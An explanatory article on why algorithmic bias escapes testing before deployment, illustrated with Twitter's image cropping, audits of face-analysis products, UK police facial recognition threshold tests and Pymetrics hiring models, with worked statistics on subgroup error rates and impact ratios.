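# Why bias in algorithms escapes testing before deployment

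## What testing for bias involves, and how a failure can go unseen

Algorithmic bias means systematically worse errors or outcomes for one group of people than for others. Developers can test for it before release, but a system that passes may still treat some people worse once it is in use. Twitter's photo-cropping tool is a well-documented example.

From 2018 Twitter cropped pictures with an algorithm that centred each crop on the point where people were likely to look first. In September 2020 users posted photographs whose previews had favoured a white face over a Black one. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes one that showed Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, in which the preview kept McConnell. Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes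 to come* (2020), that test compared two faces side by side 200 times for each pair of groups. A later study from inside the company, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), used 10,000 comparisons for each pair of groups. An unbiased algorithm would favour each group half the time, but this one favoured white women over Black men in 63.5% of comparisons. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports overall gaps of 8 points from an even split in favour of women and 4 points in favour of white people. With only 200 comparisons, chance can shift a result by about 7 points either way, so the first test could easily have missed the racial gap.

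### How a system is trained and tested

Most systems that people check for bias learn from examples. A lender that wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay, for instance, gathers records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and years in work, and labels each record with whether the borrower repaid. The label is the recorded right answer against which the lender scores a prediction. Training begins with a formula that contains many adjustable numbers. A program runs the records through the formula, compares each prediction with its label, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving.

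A model can do very well on the records it learned from by memorising them. So before training, the developer sets aside a test set, often a tenth or a fifth of the records picked at random, and uses it only at the end. The share of wrong predictions on the test set is an estimate of how often the model will be wrong about new people. The estimate holds only if future applicants resemble past ones, and a random sample of old records has the same gaps and mistakes as the rest. If the lender has hardly ever lent to people under 21, its test set will contain hardly any of them, and a low error rate is no evidence that the model is accurate for that group.

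Labels can mislead as well. The lender knows whether the people it accepted repaid, but has no label for the people it turned down. In other fields, a person has to judge what the label should be, as when a moderator decides whether a post is abusive. A developer interviewed for *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) described engineers who label data according to their own perception. Twitter's cropping model learned from recordings of where people looked in pictures. If those viewers had looked longer at some kinds of face than at others, the model would have learned to favour the same faces, and this would have been counted as correct on a test set from the same recordings. Yee and colleagues did not examine whether this happened.

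A trained model usually outputs a score, such as an estimated risk of default between 0 and 100. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an applicant. A lower threshold catches more of the people who would have defaulted but also turns away more of those who would have repaid. Error rates therefore depend on both the model and the threshold, and results at one threshold may not hold at another.

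### The four outcomes of a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the lender tries its model on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted. The model flags 150 people. A "positive" is anyone the model flags, whether or not being flagged is good for that person. Eighty of those flagged had defaulted (true positives) and 70 had repaid (false positives). Of the 850 it did not flag, 20 had defaulted (false negatives) and 830 had repaid (true negatives). All the usual rates come from these four counts.

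| Rate | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | All wrong decisions ÷ everyone | 90 of 1,000, or 9% |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ everyone who should not be flagged | 70 of 900, or 7.8% |
| False negative rate | False negatives ÷ everyone who should be flagged | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| True positive rate | True positives ÷ everyone who should be flagged | 80 of 100, or 80% |
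| Precision | True positives ÷ everyone flagged | 80 of 150, or 53% |

An error rate depends on what the number of mistakes is divided by. The same 70 mistakes amount to 7.8% of the reliable borrowers but 47% of the people flagged, so a lender that wanted to reassure the public could report only the lower figure. Two groups can also have the same error rate but be affected differently. If the model wrongly refuses ten out of every hundred people in one group and wrongly approves ten out of every hundred in another, both have an error rate of 10%, but only the first group is denied loans it would have repaid.

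Some tests don't use the labels and compare only who gets the desirable outcome. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get that outcome, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 60% of one group and 80% of another receive loans, the first group's impact ratio is 0.75. Whoever runs the test has to decide which of these measures to equalise between groups, because equalising one can create a gap in another.

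### How an average hides a group

Suppose one group makes up 1% of a test set of 10,000 people, and the system gets 30% of that group wrong and 5% of everyone else. It makes 30 errors among the group's 100 members and 495 among the other 9,900 people, for an overall error rate of 5.25%. The group's error rate is six times everyone else's, but the overall rate is only a quarter of a percentage point above the 5% it would be if the group had the same error rate as everyone else.

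The group raises the overall error rate by its share of the test set multiplied by the gap in error rates, here 1% of 25 points, or 0.25 points. The smaller the group, the larger the gap can be without noticeably changing the overall rate. Even if the system were wrong about every member of this group, the overall rate would reach only 5.95%.

The overall error rate is more misleading when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose the first version errs on 5% of everyone, and the second errs on 4% of the majority and half of the small group. The second makes 396 errors among the 9,900 people in the majority and 50 among the 100 in the small group. Its overall error rate is 4.46%, so anyone comparing only the overall rates would choose it. In the interviews by De Souza Santos and colleagues, one participant warned of a model that reaches 90% accuracy but misclassifies an entire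 class.

The obvious remedy is subgroup analysis, also called disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's results separately for each part of the population. A subgroup can be a combination of traits. In Twitter's figures, for example, the 4-point gap by race was an average of 7 points among women and 2 among men. The company's test before release had compared races and sexes separately, so it could not have shown this difference however many pairings it ran. Subgroup analysis also requires testers to think of the group and to have a record of who belongs to it. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) points out that this information is legally sensitive for race and often does not exist.

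Edge cases are kinds of input or person even rarer in the data than small groups, so ordinary testing reveals little about how a system handles them. Developers sometimes remove them on purpose. A practitioner in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) had excluded customers with incomes above ten million dollars as outliers because there were too few to model. That probably does those customers little harm, but the same reasoning is harder to defend when the rare input is the speech of a minority. In the position paper *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue that speech and text models often misclassify dialects because the test data contain none.

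Waiting for such inputs to turn up by chance is slow, so some testers build a stress test from inputs they choose, alter or collect to probe a suspected weakness. Developers in de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, described changing the shirts, positions and hands of people in photographs. One Twitter user tested the company's cropping algorithm on 92 pairings of faces on a plain white background and found a preference for Black faces, the reverse of the company's later result. Most of the photographs that Yee and colleagues used had dark backgrounds, and they suspect that the algorithm responds to contrast, though they call this explanation speculative. When they scored each photograph alone instead of joining it to another, the preference for white men over Black men also reversed. A test that used only one kind of background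 would have produced a result that looked conclusive but depended on the background.

### How teams test in practice

Recent interviews suggest that many teams do little testing for bias. Boufaied and colleagues spoke to 26 practitioners with projects across 23 countries. Twelve reported little or no evaluation of fairness. Eleven relied instead on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, which are averages that hide the results for a small group. Three used explicit fairness measures. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 of the 26 left it out of the decision, and one described it as "a cherry on top of the cake". The sample is too small to give rates for the industry, but the answers varied little with seniority or region.

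The 22 professionals in the 2025 study by de Souza Santos and colleagues all worked for one large South American software company. They tested for bias in improvised ways, under pressure to deliver, and with too little data on small groups. Data scientists and programmers did most of the checking, and the company's professional testers played only a minor part. Several participants admitted that they had not tested their models on large changes in the data, such as different lighting. The 2026 study of "bias smells", or early warning signs of bias, reports much the same. However, it drew on the same company and four projects, with interviews from the same weeks of 2024, so the two studies count as one body of evidence.

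Organisations that buy models also test for accuracy more often than for bias. Among American hospitals that used machine learning in 2024, 70.7% had evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models, and 56.9% had assessed bias, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. In 2023, the figures were 62.6% and 45%.

Bias testing is routine at regulated American lenders because regulators send examiners to check. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, and everyone who worked at a regulated lender described a dedicated unit for preventing discrimination. One of them admitted that the lender would not review its models for bias without the legal risk. The units' practices vary widely. They mostly test for bias by race and sex, although the law also protects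 other traits, and many lenders estimate race from surname and address because they are reluctant to ask. One institution rates a model as low risk if its predicted default rates for each group match the historical ones, so a model that reproduces past disparities passes. At some lenders, the engineers who build a model are not allowed to see its bias test results, so when told to change the model they have to guess how. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for unjustified disparities in outcomes from its main rule on credit discrimination, which may weaken the pressure to test.

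Many bias tests have been published for systems built on language models, but practitioners often cannot use them. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 practitioners who check such systems for output that demeans or erases social groups. All of them had rejected public tests as too different from the product they were checking, and many had built their own from private data. Half distrusted public test sets altogether, partly because the answers may have been in a model's training data.

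### Why careful testing can still miss a failure

More time and better habits would catch some of these failures, but a careful team can still miss bias, for at least eight reasons. A good average can hide poor results for one group, as it did with facial recognition for the British police. An audit that pools different jobs can make a hiring tool look fair overall while it screens out Black applicants for some of them. Some groups are too small to measure, a problem that New York City's audit law for hiring tools has run into. Sometimes the data has no label for the patients a model serves badly, as happened with chest X-rays. The outcomes used to check predictions may themselves be biased, so a hospital algorithm can predict its target well and still treat the people it ranks unfairly. Good and bad models can get the same score on a test set. The population can change between the test and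 real use, as Amsterdam found when it tried out an algorithm on welfare applications. And a test may be nothing like the work a system will do, so language models can pass simple questions about bias and fail realistic tasks.

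## British police facial recognition was accurate on average and wrong far more often for Black women

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* (2018) that face-analysis software could do well on average and badly for darker-skinned women. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The photographs researchers normally used for testing were little help, because 80% of the people in one well-known collection and 86% in another had lighter skin, and only 4% and 7% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, 21% of whom were darker-skinned women.

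| Product | Error rate, everyone | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% |

Separate figures for sex and skin type would have revealed only part of the problem. Microsoft's product was wrong about 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

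Microsoft and IBM replied that they were improving their products, and Face++ did not reply. IBM reported that its new version misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women in the company's own test. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the audit on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM, well above IBM's own figure. Two companies not covered by the first audit had higher error rates, 22.5% at Kairos and 31.4% at Amazon. Public criticism probably helped, since all three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months.

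Recognising who someone is differs from guessing their sex, as Amazon objected, but recognition software has similar gaps. In 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported tests of 189 recognition algorithms. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In database searches, African American women had the highest rate of false matches, although some of the most accurate algorithms had hardly any gap.

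NIST still runs these tests. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a recent figure from the Federation of American Scientists. The most accurate system of March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for women over 65 from West Africa as for men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. These two groups are the extremes among many combinations of region, sex and age, so most gaps are much smaller.

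### How the laboratory tested the police system

One of the facial recognition systems that British police use identifies unknown suspects from photographs, usually taken from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells or social media. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million photographs of people police have detained. Cognitec's software scores how closely each of these resembles the suspect and returns a list of the best candidates. If there is a threshold, the list includes only faces that score above it and may be empty. A trained operator checks the list, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

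A search can miss a suspect whose photograph is in the database, or return someone else when the suspect has no photograph there. The second error is a false positive. The false positive rate here is the share of searches that return at least one candidate, counting only searches for people who are not in the database.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to measure both kinds of error. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), is dated October, and the Home Office published it in December. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to test a different product. The volunteers were police cadets under 18 and people from agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory added one photograph of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000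 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. It then searched the database using the volunteers' other photographs in place of pictures of suspects. The volunteer's reference photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches, and the laboratory removed it for another 3,914, so that the correct result was an empty list.

When the right person was in the database, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. In two of the other three, the right person ranked second, and in the third the software could not process the photograph. With so few failures, the success rate could not differ much between groups.

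However, this figure leaves out every search for someone who was not in the database. The laboratory also measured it without a threshold. Without one, the software always returns its best candidates, so every candidate is wrong when the person is absent. The laboratory had to set a threshold and count separately how often the software correctly returned no one.

### How the threshold hides or reveals the gap

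The first seven rows below give false positive rates at five thresholds. The last row gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
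| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Right person found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.8, false positives occurred in 0.04% of searches for White people of either sex, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At 0.9 there were none, so a test at that setting alone would have shown no difference in false positives between groups. At 0.85 Black women had the highest rate, 1.2%, but that was only about seven false positives, and the laboratory judged the differences between groups too small to distinguish from chance. A very low threshold would also hide the gap, because every search would return someone and every group would have a false positive rate of 100%.

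A high threshold creates a different gap, in how often the software finds the right person. At 0.9 it did so in 99% of searches for Asian men, about 91% for White men and 83% for Black men. For men and women together, the figures were 98% for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A missed match does little harm to the person police are looking for, but it can matter to the victim if the crime then goes unsolved.

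Which of these gaps occurs in practice depends on the threshold that police use, which the Home Office and police chiefs have refused to disclose. In its summary, however, the Home Office says that over 99% of searches find the right person "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's results, the share reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where false positives for Black women are common. The "limited set of circumstances" in which the Home Office says the bias arises therefore probably includes normal use.

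### Why sex and ethnicity have to be combined

If the laboratory had reported rates only by sex and by ethnicity, the highest rate at 0.8 would have been 5.5%, for Black people. The rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Neither breakdown would have shown the 9.9% rate for Black women, because the figure for women averages it with 3.0% for Asian women and 0.1% for White women, and the figure for Black people averages it with 0.4% for Black men. Researchers call a group defined by a combination of traits, such as Black women, intersectional.

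No one can reliably work out the rates for Black women or Black men from the separate rates for sex and ethnicity. The overall rate was 2.7%. Women's rate was 1.4 times that, and Black people's was twice that. Multiplying the overall rate by both ratios gives an estimate of 7.7% for Black women, which is somewhat too low. The same method gives 3.1% for Black men, nearly eight times their actual rate. It fails because the difference between the sexes varied by ethnic group. The difference was very large among Black volunteers, while among Asian volunteers men had the higher rate, though that could be due to chance.

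Black women made up 15% of the volunteers but accounted for more than half of the false positives at 0.8. The test would have been worse at revealing this if the volunteers had matched the country's demographic mix. The laboratory cites 2021 census figures showing that 4% of people in England and Wales are Black, so about 2% are Black women. If the volunteers had matched the census and each group's false positive rate had stayed the same, the overall rate at 0.8 would have been about 0.7% instead of 2.7%. A test of 401 people would also have included only about eight Black women.

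The false positive rate also varied with age. At a threshold of 0.8, it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The laboratory did not break the results down by age, sex and ethnicity together, so the rate for young Black women is unknown and may well be higher than the 9.9% for Black women overall. Splitting the 60 Black women into four age bands would have left about 15 in each, too few for a useful estimate.

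### How certain the figures are

Sixty Black women are too few for a precise estimate. The laboratory reports a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for their rate at the 0.8 threshold, so the true rate probably lies between 5% and 15%. The laboratory ran nearly 600 searches for Black women, but it used about ten photographs of each, and if one picture of a woman resembles a stranger in the database, her other pictures probably will too. If every search had been for a different woman, the standard error would have been about half as large.

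The gap is clear, because even a 5% rate for Black women would be far above the rate for Black men, which is unlikely to be much more than 1%. But the ratios that the press and politicians have quoted are unreliable. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for White women at certain settings. The rate for White women at a setting of 0.8 is based on roughly one false positive, so a second would have halved the ratio.

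The laboratory reported no separate result for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity. It counted them in the overall rates but compared only the three largest ethnic groups in the population and in arrest records. Only eight of the 24 were women, so if the software had made a false match on every photograph of one of them, the rate for these women would have risen by more than 12 points. The groups that the laboratory did compare were broad. "Asian" covered people of Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other backgrounds, and a single rate for all of them could hide a difference between them, as the rate for all women did.

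### How the test differed from real searches

The volunteers' photographs were much better than most pictures from a crime scene. Every face was in focus and fully visible, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart. Some volunteers wore sunglasses or hats, and the lighting was often uneven, but none of the pictures were taken from above by a distant camera at night. The laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores, so police may need different thresholds for different kinds of picture. A poor photograph usually scores lower against the right person, which gives police a reason to lower the threshold. In the test, lowering the threshold produced more false positives for every group. The test therefore doesn't show how often the software returns the wrong person from CCTV images.

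The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test and has a different mix of people. Arrest figures used by the laboratory give a rough idea of that mix: among the six groups, White men account for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If custody photographs follow the same pattern, a search for a White man compares his photograph with those of more than 400 times as many White men as in the test, while a search for a Black woman covers about six times as many Black women. More photographs mean more chances of a close resemblance, so false positives would be more common for everyone, and the gap between the groups might be narrower than the laboratory found. The laboratory notes that the mix of people in the database can affect the gap, but it did not test a database with a realistic mix.

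### Who is harmed, and who police search for

When this system returns a false positive, the stranger whose custody photograph comes up may become a suspect. That stranger usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for, so the number of Black women who wrongly appear in results depends partly on how often police search for Black women.

The laboratory estimated the size of this effect by reweighting its searches. With a threshold of 0.7 and equal numbers of searches for all six groups, Black women made up 37% of the strangers who came top of the list, and White men made up 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and White men's rose to 29%. It concluded that who police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

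This is a fair point about the total number of people affected, but the algorithm's bias still matters. In the version that matches arrests, Black women are the subject of 1% of searches but make up 9% of the strangers ranked first. Asian men are the subject of 7% of searches and make up 27% of those strangers. White men are the subject of 69% of searches and make up only 29%.

The choice of whom to scan can itself be biased. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) gives figures, first reported by the Guardian, for a different system, in which officers photograph someone on a phone and look for a match. In 2025, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers scanned, 11% of those arrested in the area and about 7% of its population. The scans covered only 271 people, and the force said it was reviewing its approach. An accurate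 algorithm would not remove this kind of difference, and a test on volunteers cannot detect it.

### What police did with the results

Police had been searching for faces on the database for about ten years by the time of the laboratory's test. The Home Office dates the first use to 2013, while Wilding and Boffey date it to 2014. The system was upgraded in 2021, and Home Office tests the next year found that the new version returned seven times as many correct matches. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the independent test in the winter of 2023.

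The laboratory's first findings reached the Home Office in March 2024, ministers learned of the bias that October, and the final report arrived in April 2025, according to the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, that officials had told it only the week before, despite regular contact.

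Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council first responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. DESIblitz quotes the council's lead for the database as saying that the decision to return to the lower threshold was "not taken lightly" and best protected the public.

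The council's argument is hard to assess because the published figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. If real searches followed the same pattern, most of the matches that forces lost would have been false leads. But blurred pictures of the right person score lower than the test photographs did, so the higher threshold may also have excluded many correct matches. Police could have found out by checking which matches in a sample of solved cases the higher threshold would have removed.

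Forces appear to have kept the lower threshold. According to CaraComp, the police inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. By the police chiefs' count, the higher threshold had returned matches in only 14% of searches, though the inspectorate may have counted matches differently.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong match was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group. Idemia's scores are not on a scale comparable with Cognitec's.

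The gaps returned outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, false positive rates were 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although differences of this size between the six groups could be due to chance. At a threshold of 7,727, the software missed 5% of correct matches overall, but 9.8% for Black women and 4.7% for Black men. The laboratory judged this gap unlikely to be due to chance.

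The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which is a broader claim than the test supports. The test used clear photographs and a database of 180,000, and under those conditions a wide range of thresholds was safe. With CCTV pictures, some correct matches would score lower, and with 19 million custody photographs, some wrong ones would score higher. The safe range could then shrink or disappear, and police would again have to choose between missing suspects and accepting false positives that may affect some groups more than others.

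Lord Alton, who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked the Home Secretary in a letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to keep to the settings without significant bias or could choose others. He also asked whether forces were still using the old algorithm outside the pilot of the new one. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to start operational tests early in 2026. It now says forces can begin to adopt the new software in 2027.

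### Whether human review catches the errors

The Home Office defends the existing system mainly by saying that the algorithm makes no decisions. Police must treat its results as intelligence, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must check every match and look for other evidence before acting. These checks could remove many false positives, but the laboratory tested only the software, not how well operators reject a wrong face. That may be hard to do, because the software has picked the closest resemblances from millions of photographs.

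According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. Lord Alton's letter cites allegations that face recognition errors led police to arrest innocent men from ethnic minorities. In February 2026, the Guardian reported one case in which police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away.

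The government asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of it. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the kind of search that the laboratory tested, "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the software that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted,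 so a search could falsely match someone who should not have been in the database.

The government plans a law that would require independent tests of police technology for bias by age, sex and race. Such a test had found the bias in this system two years earlier, so the law will make little difference unless it also controls the threshold and how officers use the results. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says police are failing to log their searches, so people could wrongly become suspects without finding out why.

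## A hiring tool looked fair overall and screened out Black applicants for particular jobs

The police algorithm did one task, so splitting its results by sex and ethnicity was enough to show the gap. A company that sells hiring tools may build hundreds of models, each for a different job. If an audit combines their results, the total can look fair even though some models screen out one group.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from Pymetrics, whose models score job applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the models recommended Black applicants nearly as often as White applicants. But for about one in ten of the positions that the researchers could test, the models recommended Black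 applicants far less often than the group they recommended most often.

### How Pymetrics built a model for each job

The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. Applicants do well if they play similarly to people who already do the job.

To build a model for a job, Pymetrics had at least 50 of the client's current employees in that job play the games. It used their results as positive examples and random players from its database for comparison. It then trained the model to separate the two groups and give each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, 58% of a position's applicants were recommended. Employers could still consider the others, but they probably seldom did, since positions averaged 2,404 applications.

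The formula did not use race or sex, but groups can differ in how they play. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), an audit of Pymetrics, compared racial groups on each of 64 measures of play and found a significant difference in 17% to 33% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test. If a bank's current analysts are mostly White, a model trained on them may favour a style of play that is more common among White applicants, whether or not that style helps anyone do the job.

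### How the company tested for bias before release

Pymetrics knew of this risk and tested every model for it. The company assembled a "bias group", typically of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal proportions from each demographic group. It ran the new model on these players and divided the lowest group's pass rate by the highest group's. This impact ratio had to be above 0.8 both when the model passed the top half of players and when it passed only the top 30%. If a model failed, Pymetrics tried other combinations of game measures. If none worked, it could ask the client to choose different employees as examples. It did not release a model until one passed.

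Wilson and colleagues checked this procedure in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to their university, and four Pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, though the auditors kept control of the findings. They examined the code for seven completed models and had the full data for one. They also tried to sneak a biased model past the checks by feeding in distorted examples of employees, but failed each time. They concluded that Pymetrics had passed. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) later presented the case as an example of accountable AI "done well".

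The audit established that Pymetrics ran its test correctly, but the auditors had doubts about whether the test predicted how real applicants would be treated. The bias group consisted of people who had applied for other jobs and had chosen to state their race. Black players in that group might do as well as White players on a model for financial analysts, while Black applicants for analyst jobs at a particular bank do worse. Pymetrics said it rechecked its models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed, which the auditors considered a reasonable safeguard. But the agreed scope of the audit did not include those checks, combinations of race and sex, or whether the games predict performance at work.

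### The four-fifths rule and its significance test

American regulators look for adverse impact, which means that a hiring procedure selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. Their guidelines, which date from 1978, measure this with the impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the gap was also too large to put down to chance, which they judged with this formula:

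z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, and s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it. The two groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. The part after the division sign is the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance if the model treated both groups alike. A z of 1.96 or more is usually considered statistically significant. If the two groups had equal rates, a gap that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

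Suppose a model recommends 21 of 30 White applicants and 15 of 30 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.71, but z is only 1.6, so the position does not count as showing adverse impact. With the same rates and 60 applicants in each group, z is 2.2 and the position does count.

Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. An employer can defend a test that excludes one group more often by showing that the test is relevant to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) states the legal question as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, warns that the Trump administration is attacking the protection against adverse impact. A 2025 executive order targets liability for unintended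 disparities, but its effect on hiring cases is still unclear.

### What changed when the researchers separated the positions

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
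| The same, corrected for many tests | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions, after correction | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The pooled gap between Black and White applicants is certainly real, with a z-score of about 40 because there are so many applications. But the impact ratio is 0.90, so the tool passes the usual four-fifths standard.

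When tested individually, 17.6% of the positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. Some of these would be false alarms, because hundreds of tests will produce a few significant results by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter cutoff, so that on average no more than 5% of the positions it flags are false alarms. That left 82 positions, of which perhaps four are false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figure still matters in law, because a regulator may investigate a single employer.

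Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to those 82 positions. The models would have recommended 11,513 more of these applications if they had selected Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points, compared with 6 points between Black and White applicants in the pooled figures. The shortfall for Asian applicants was larger, at 29,320 applications, because far more Asian people applied, although a smaller share of positions was affected.

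The affected positions also tended to be popular, averaging about 490 applications from Black people, compared with no more than about 170 for the other tested positions. This is partly because the test detects a gap more easily when there are more applicants, so it probably missed some less popular positions with equally large gaps.

### How opposite biases cancel

In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana, who co-wrote the study, explains the problem with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each of two such jobs.

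| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.71 for White applicants |
| Finance job | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

The selection rates for both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled rates are equal across racial groups. Black applicants who want to work in finance don't benefit when the warehouse model favors other Black applicants.

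A gap in one job can also disappear from the pooled figures without an opposite bias elsewhere, because most of the other jobs are fair. If the tool recommends 58% of both groups for nine jobs, and 58% of White applicants but 29% of Black applicants for a tenth, the pooled ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 0.95, provided each job attracts the same number of applicants from each group.

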